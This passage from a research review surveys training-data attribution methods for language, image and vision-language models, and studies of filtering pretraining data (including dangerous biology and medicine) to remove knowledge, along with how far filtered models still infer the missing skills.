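where H_test describes the curvature of the test loss. The new term is large when the examples push the weights in similar directions. It raised the correlation in all six combinations of dataset and model, by up to 0.67. It may still miss a link that 64 crops have taught thoroughly, because it uses the same gradients as the single scores, and these can be close to zero for examples that the model has already learned.

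A sum can also be misleading because its parts can cancel out. If half the examples in a group raise the probability of an answer and the other half lower it by the same amount, the group's score is zero, just as if none of them had any effect. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) divides a group into clusters of examples with similar effects to reveal such differences. Standard group estimates tended to have larger errors when the members' effects varied more. The paper measured these errors against a mathematical approximation of the model's response, which is less direct evidence than retraining the model.

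For image generators, *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well the model would explain a generated picture if a whole group, such as one artistic style, had been missing from training. This avoids adding up scores. Retraining without each group would require a new model every time, so *GUDA* starts from the full model and uses machine unlearning, which is further training intended to remove the influence of particular data. The group's score is the difference between how well the full model and the altered model explain the picture. On a set of small photographs, this was about 100 times as fast as retraining. It identified the main contributing group more reliably than comparing images by similarity or adjusting for examples one at a time. But someone has to define the groups first, and a developer who doesn't know that 64 crops belong together cannot test them as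 a group.

### Attribution in vision-language models

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces a VLM's output to parts of a training example as well as to the whole example. Its method, MOSAIC, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the model's internal vectors into many features, with only a few active at a time. MOSAIC trains these features to respond to connected regions of an image and to the phrases that describe them, then divides each training example's influence among the features. For a question about a chest X-ray, it could identify an X-ray in the training data, the relevant area of that image and the matching words in its report.

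Yao and colleagues tested MOSAIC on versions of Qwen and Gemma. To check whether the features matter, they removed the 256 most influential ones while Gemma answered questions about photographs, which changed 38.3% of the answers. Removing the 256 most active features instead changed only 8.3%. This supports the ranking of features, but it doesn't test whether retraining without the influential examples would have changed the answers.

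When Yao and colleagues removed the image, the ranking of training examples changed greatly. In the most extreme case, the rank correlation between the rankings with and without the image was −0.797, so examples near the top of one tended to be near the bottom of the other. The ranking of features changed less, with correlations as high as 0.795. This fits the crop experiment, in which models did much better with a picture than with its name. The examples that support an answer to a question with a picture may differ from those that support the same answer to a text question, so a developer who checks only one kind of question could miss important data. MOSAIC also starts from single examples, so near-duplicates could hide each other's influence, as the 64 crops do.

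### Training on filtered data

Removing data before training gives a more direct test of what the data contribute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on potentially dangerous areas of biology. They kept the total amount of training the same. Their filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of pretraining. In a shorter final phase, a strict version of the filter removed 9.36% and a more selective one removed 4.96%.

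The filtered models scored at chance on the removed subject when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and they did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues had to choose the questions carefully, because picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test, where guessing gives 25%. A model can therefore seem to have kept knowledge that it never had. The filtered models showed no loss of general ability on tests of academic knowledge, common sense and reading. They could also answer questions on the removed subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so they lacked the facts but not the ability to use them.

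In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. In one set of experiments, they removed different shares of the tokens, from 3% to 50%. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than removing documents did.

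With either token filtering or document filtering, the largest models scored about chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. On medical text, the largest model with token filtering did as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. For both methods, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size.

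Document filtering may do worse because useful fragments remain in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some basic French although its training documents were in English, apparently from short French quotations scattered through them. Zhou and colleagues also found that screening examples one at a time can miss what a model learns from them together.

There is less evidence for models trained on images and text. In the zebra experiment, removing at most 9% of the paired data made LLaVA name the missing concepts far less often. But the filter removed only the link between pictures and words, and left in place what the image encoder and the language model had each learned about zebras. The main results cover only the missing concepts, so they don't show how such a filter affects general ability.

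### What the rest of the data can teach

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a model can partly learn a skill even when examples of it are filtered out of the training data. In one experiment, Marosi and Antal trained small models on chess games in which nobody gave check. They then tested the models on positions where the king was in check, so the player had to move the king out of danger, block the attack or capture the attacker.

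When the models trained without checks ranked only the legal replies, they ranked the move actually played highest in 65 to 68% of games. The figure for models trained on ordinary games was 68 to 71%, so the filter made almost no difference to this ability. A second test measured whether the models knew which moves were legal. It compared the same two moves in a pair of positions, with one move legal only in the first position and the other legal only in the second. The models trained without checks preferred the legal move in both positions for 65 to 78% of pairs, compared with 93 to 97% for ordinary models, so they had learned only part of what makes a reply legal.

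Marosi and Antal also have a formula for what happens when a filter leaves some examples in place. If f is the share that remains, the odds of a correct answer are

odds(f) = f × odds(all examples) + (1 − f) × odds(no examples)

The odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with all the examples (odds of 9) and 50% of the time with none (odds of 1). If 10% of the examples remain, the odds are 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, so the model would be right about 64% of the time. Removing 90% of the examples would therefore lower its accuracy by about 26 percentage points, compared with 40 for removing all of them.

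The formula compares models that are equally good at predicting the rest of the data. It worked well for chess positions with a king in check and, in models with 7 billion parameters, for the capitals of countries. For brackets, molecular formulas and the board game Othello, it was less accurate unless Marosi and Antal adjusted it to the results.

Developers could also use smaller models to predict the effect of withholding data from a large one. Experiments on models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters predicted how much withholding data would delay six skills in 7-billion-parameter models, with an average error of 0.058 nats (a unit of prediction loss). The forecast starts from the large model's progress when nothing is withheld, so a developer would need to already know that progress or estimate it.

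A filtered model can catch up if the missing data become available later. In another experiment, Marosi and Antal cut text about the programming language Rust to 3% of its usual share. A 7-billion-parameter model then predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model at the same general level. After they restored the Rust text, the filtered model closed half of this gap, evidently because its general progress had prepared it for Rust. It needed 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

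### When does removed knowledge survive?

These results are easier to reconcile if one asks whether the remaining data imply what the filter removed. Books on history and physics hardly ever imply which drug treats which disease, so a model trained without medical texts can't infer it. But ordinary chess games show how every piece moves and attacks, and a good reply to a check depends largely on that.

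The city task is an extreme case, because thousands of documents determined the hidden city without naming it. A filter that looked for statements of the answer would have kept all of them. The filters for biology and medicine had an easier task because they covered a whole subject, so they probably removed most of the documents that could have implied a missing fact as well as those that stated it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It adds that researchers don't yet fully understand how the contents of training data lead to a model's abilities.

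Larger models might be better at recovering what a filter removed, since GPT-4 inferred hidden facts better than GPT-3.5 did. Rathi and Radford found that filters become more effective with scale, but they measured the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, which can widen while both improve. Marosi and Antal also found that this gap widens as models progress, because the rest of the data contributes less and less compared with the skill's own examples. Neither result shows that a much larger model would fail to infer a particular fact.

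A data filter is itself a prediction. *DETER* (2026) points out that it estimates which data teach a subject, which is only a proxy for what the model will learn from the remaining text.

### What data curators can do now

For ordinary training, Wiedemer and colleagues recommend that curators add examples of rare objects instead of more examples of common ones. Their evidence is a correlation across existing datasets. A stronger test would be to train two models on the same number of images, but with a more balanced selection of objects for one of them.

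They can also widen the range of combinations, especially with pairs that connect otherwise separate groups. Experiments by Uselis and colleagues support adding variety, but only with small classifiers and simple pictures. The advice about connecting groups comes from their mathematics. It is easy to follow but untested on web data.

Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores can work worse than choosing at random. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B for seven tasks. Selecting by ordinary influence scores gave an average result of 57.3, compared with 63.0 for random selection, probably because the top examples were too similar to one another. Adding their term for pairs, which penalises examples that resemble those already chosen, raised the average to 66.9. But on grade-school maths, simply choosing examples similar to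 the test questions worked even better.

Whatever data they select, curators should test the trained model on whole images as well as parts of them, and with words as well as pictures. In the crop experiment, testing only on crops would have missed the models' success with whole photographs, and testing only with names would have missed most of it. Recording the probability the model assigns to the right answer also helps, since the model may have learned something that doesn't yet appear in its written answers.

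After removing data, a curator should use more than one kind of test to check for abilities that the remaining data might imply. The chess models looked almost unaffected on one test and clearly worse on another. Training small models with and without a whole group of examples can give an early warning before an expensive run, and Marosi and Antal's forecasts suggest that the results can carry over to larger models. This works only for skills that small models can learn. Rathi and Radford tried their medical exams on models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters, but even the unfiltered models did too badly for the exams to show whether the filter had worked.
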